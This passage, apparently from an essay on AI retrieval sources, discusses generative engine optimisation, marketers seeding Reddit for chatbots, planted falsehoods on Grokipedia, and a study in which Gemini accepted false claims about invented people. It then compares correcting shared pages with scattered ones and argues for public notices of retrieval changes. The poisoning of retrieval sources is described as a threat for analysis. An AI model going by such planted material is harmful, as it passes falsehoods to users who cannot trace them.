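Publishers and companies respond by writing for the systems that select content, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports that companies post lists that rank their own products highly and pay people to praise those products on Reddit. Brands and news publishers have also opened Reddit accounts to supply chatbots with content, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025).

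Writing to be cited is sometimes useful. A transport authority does this when it puts its main result and main caveat in the same short paragraph, and an agent that reads only an extract will then be better informed.

Heavy use of a source gives people a reason to manipulate it, and the manipulation reduces the source's value. Reddit was valuable because it held ordinary people's opinions. If OpenAI did turn away from Reddit because marketers had moved in, the marketers will probably move to whatever replaces it. In the week when Reddit's citations collapsed, LinkedIn's rose by about a third across the AI systems that Brandlight tracks, and Brandlight advised its clients that they could compete for the space. A system that keeps changing its sources may stay ahead of manipulation for a while, but each change makes its choices harder for everyone else to follow.

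Some people go further and plant falsehoods. DiResta and Robertson note that Grokipedia's edit logs contained vandalism and attempts to give articles a political slant, alongside genuine corrections. Evidence on the effect of false material is mixed. As described earlier, Metales and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept every false claim about invented people, whereas pages with altered facts barely reduced accuracy in Yu and colleagues' simulation. The results probably differ because Yu's system also had truthful pages on each question, while no other page mentioned the invented people. If so, planted material is most dangerous on obscure subjects, such as a local bus lane, which may have only a few pages about them.

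### One place to correct

A single correction to a shared source reaches everyone who reads it afterwards, an important advantage that these cases can obscure. Suppose one in 2,000 readers reports a certain error, and an editor fixes it at once. A page with 1,000 readers a day will be wrong for two days on average and will mislead about 2,000 people. If the same error is on 50 separate pages with 20 readers a day each, each page will take about 100 days to get its first report and will also mislead about 2,000 people, for a total of 100,000.

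The shared page does better even though its error spreads 50 times as fast. This is because the number of readers who see an error before someone reports it doesn't depend on how quickly they arrive, a point critics of shared summaries tend to leave out.

The example depends on readers who can recognise the error, a way to report it and an editor who responds. During the freeze, Grokipedia had only the first two. Users continued to submit about 216 suggestions a week, but none had any effect, so nobody could correct errors at their shared source. Agents also make it less likely that someone will recognise an error. A person who reads that SpaceX is still a private company may know this is wrong and complain, but an agent usually passes the statement on, and its user may not know which page it came from.

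An agent that relies on a stored copy of a page, or on another model's answer, may repeat an error long after the page has been corrected. Groups of agents may also keep a claim circulating among themselves, as in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment.

Wikipedia comes closest to meeting all the conditions. It keeps a public record of every edit, including edits later reversed, and of the arguments about them. Anyone who finds a mistake can see when it was added and usually remove it. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* according to which this openness makes bias "visible and contestable". *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study based on a copy of nearly all of Grokipedia made soon after its launch, could not directly follow individual edits and editors there as it could have on Wikipedia.

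Wikipedia's openness doesn't guarantee good articles. Adair hasn't fixed the flaws in his own entry because the site's rules forbid people from editing their own biographies. But anyone can see what the entry contains and challenge it.

Private retrieval decisions are much harder to challenge. When ChatGPT's use of Reddit changed, there was no dated record of the change, no stated reason and no page where people could object. Newspapers and libraries have always selected material too, but Klonick and DiResta point out that a reader could at least see the source and work out which institution had chosen it.

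Correction also works better for errors than for omissions. Any reader can find a false sentence on a shared page. But if a search system stops retrieving the one thread that mentions frightened cyclists, readers of its answers won't see that anything is missing, and the people who wrote the thread will have no reason to think anything has changed. The thread contains no error, so editing it wouldn't help.

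AI companies have some reason for secrecy, since publishing a ranking rule would show people how to manipulate the ranking. They could still publish a dated notice when they sharply reduce their use of a major source, without revealing the rule. Marketers would learn little from the notice that they can't already buy from a tracking firm. Everyone else would no longer have to guess whether a change was a decision, a side effect of another company's decision, or a fault in somebody's data.
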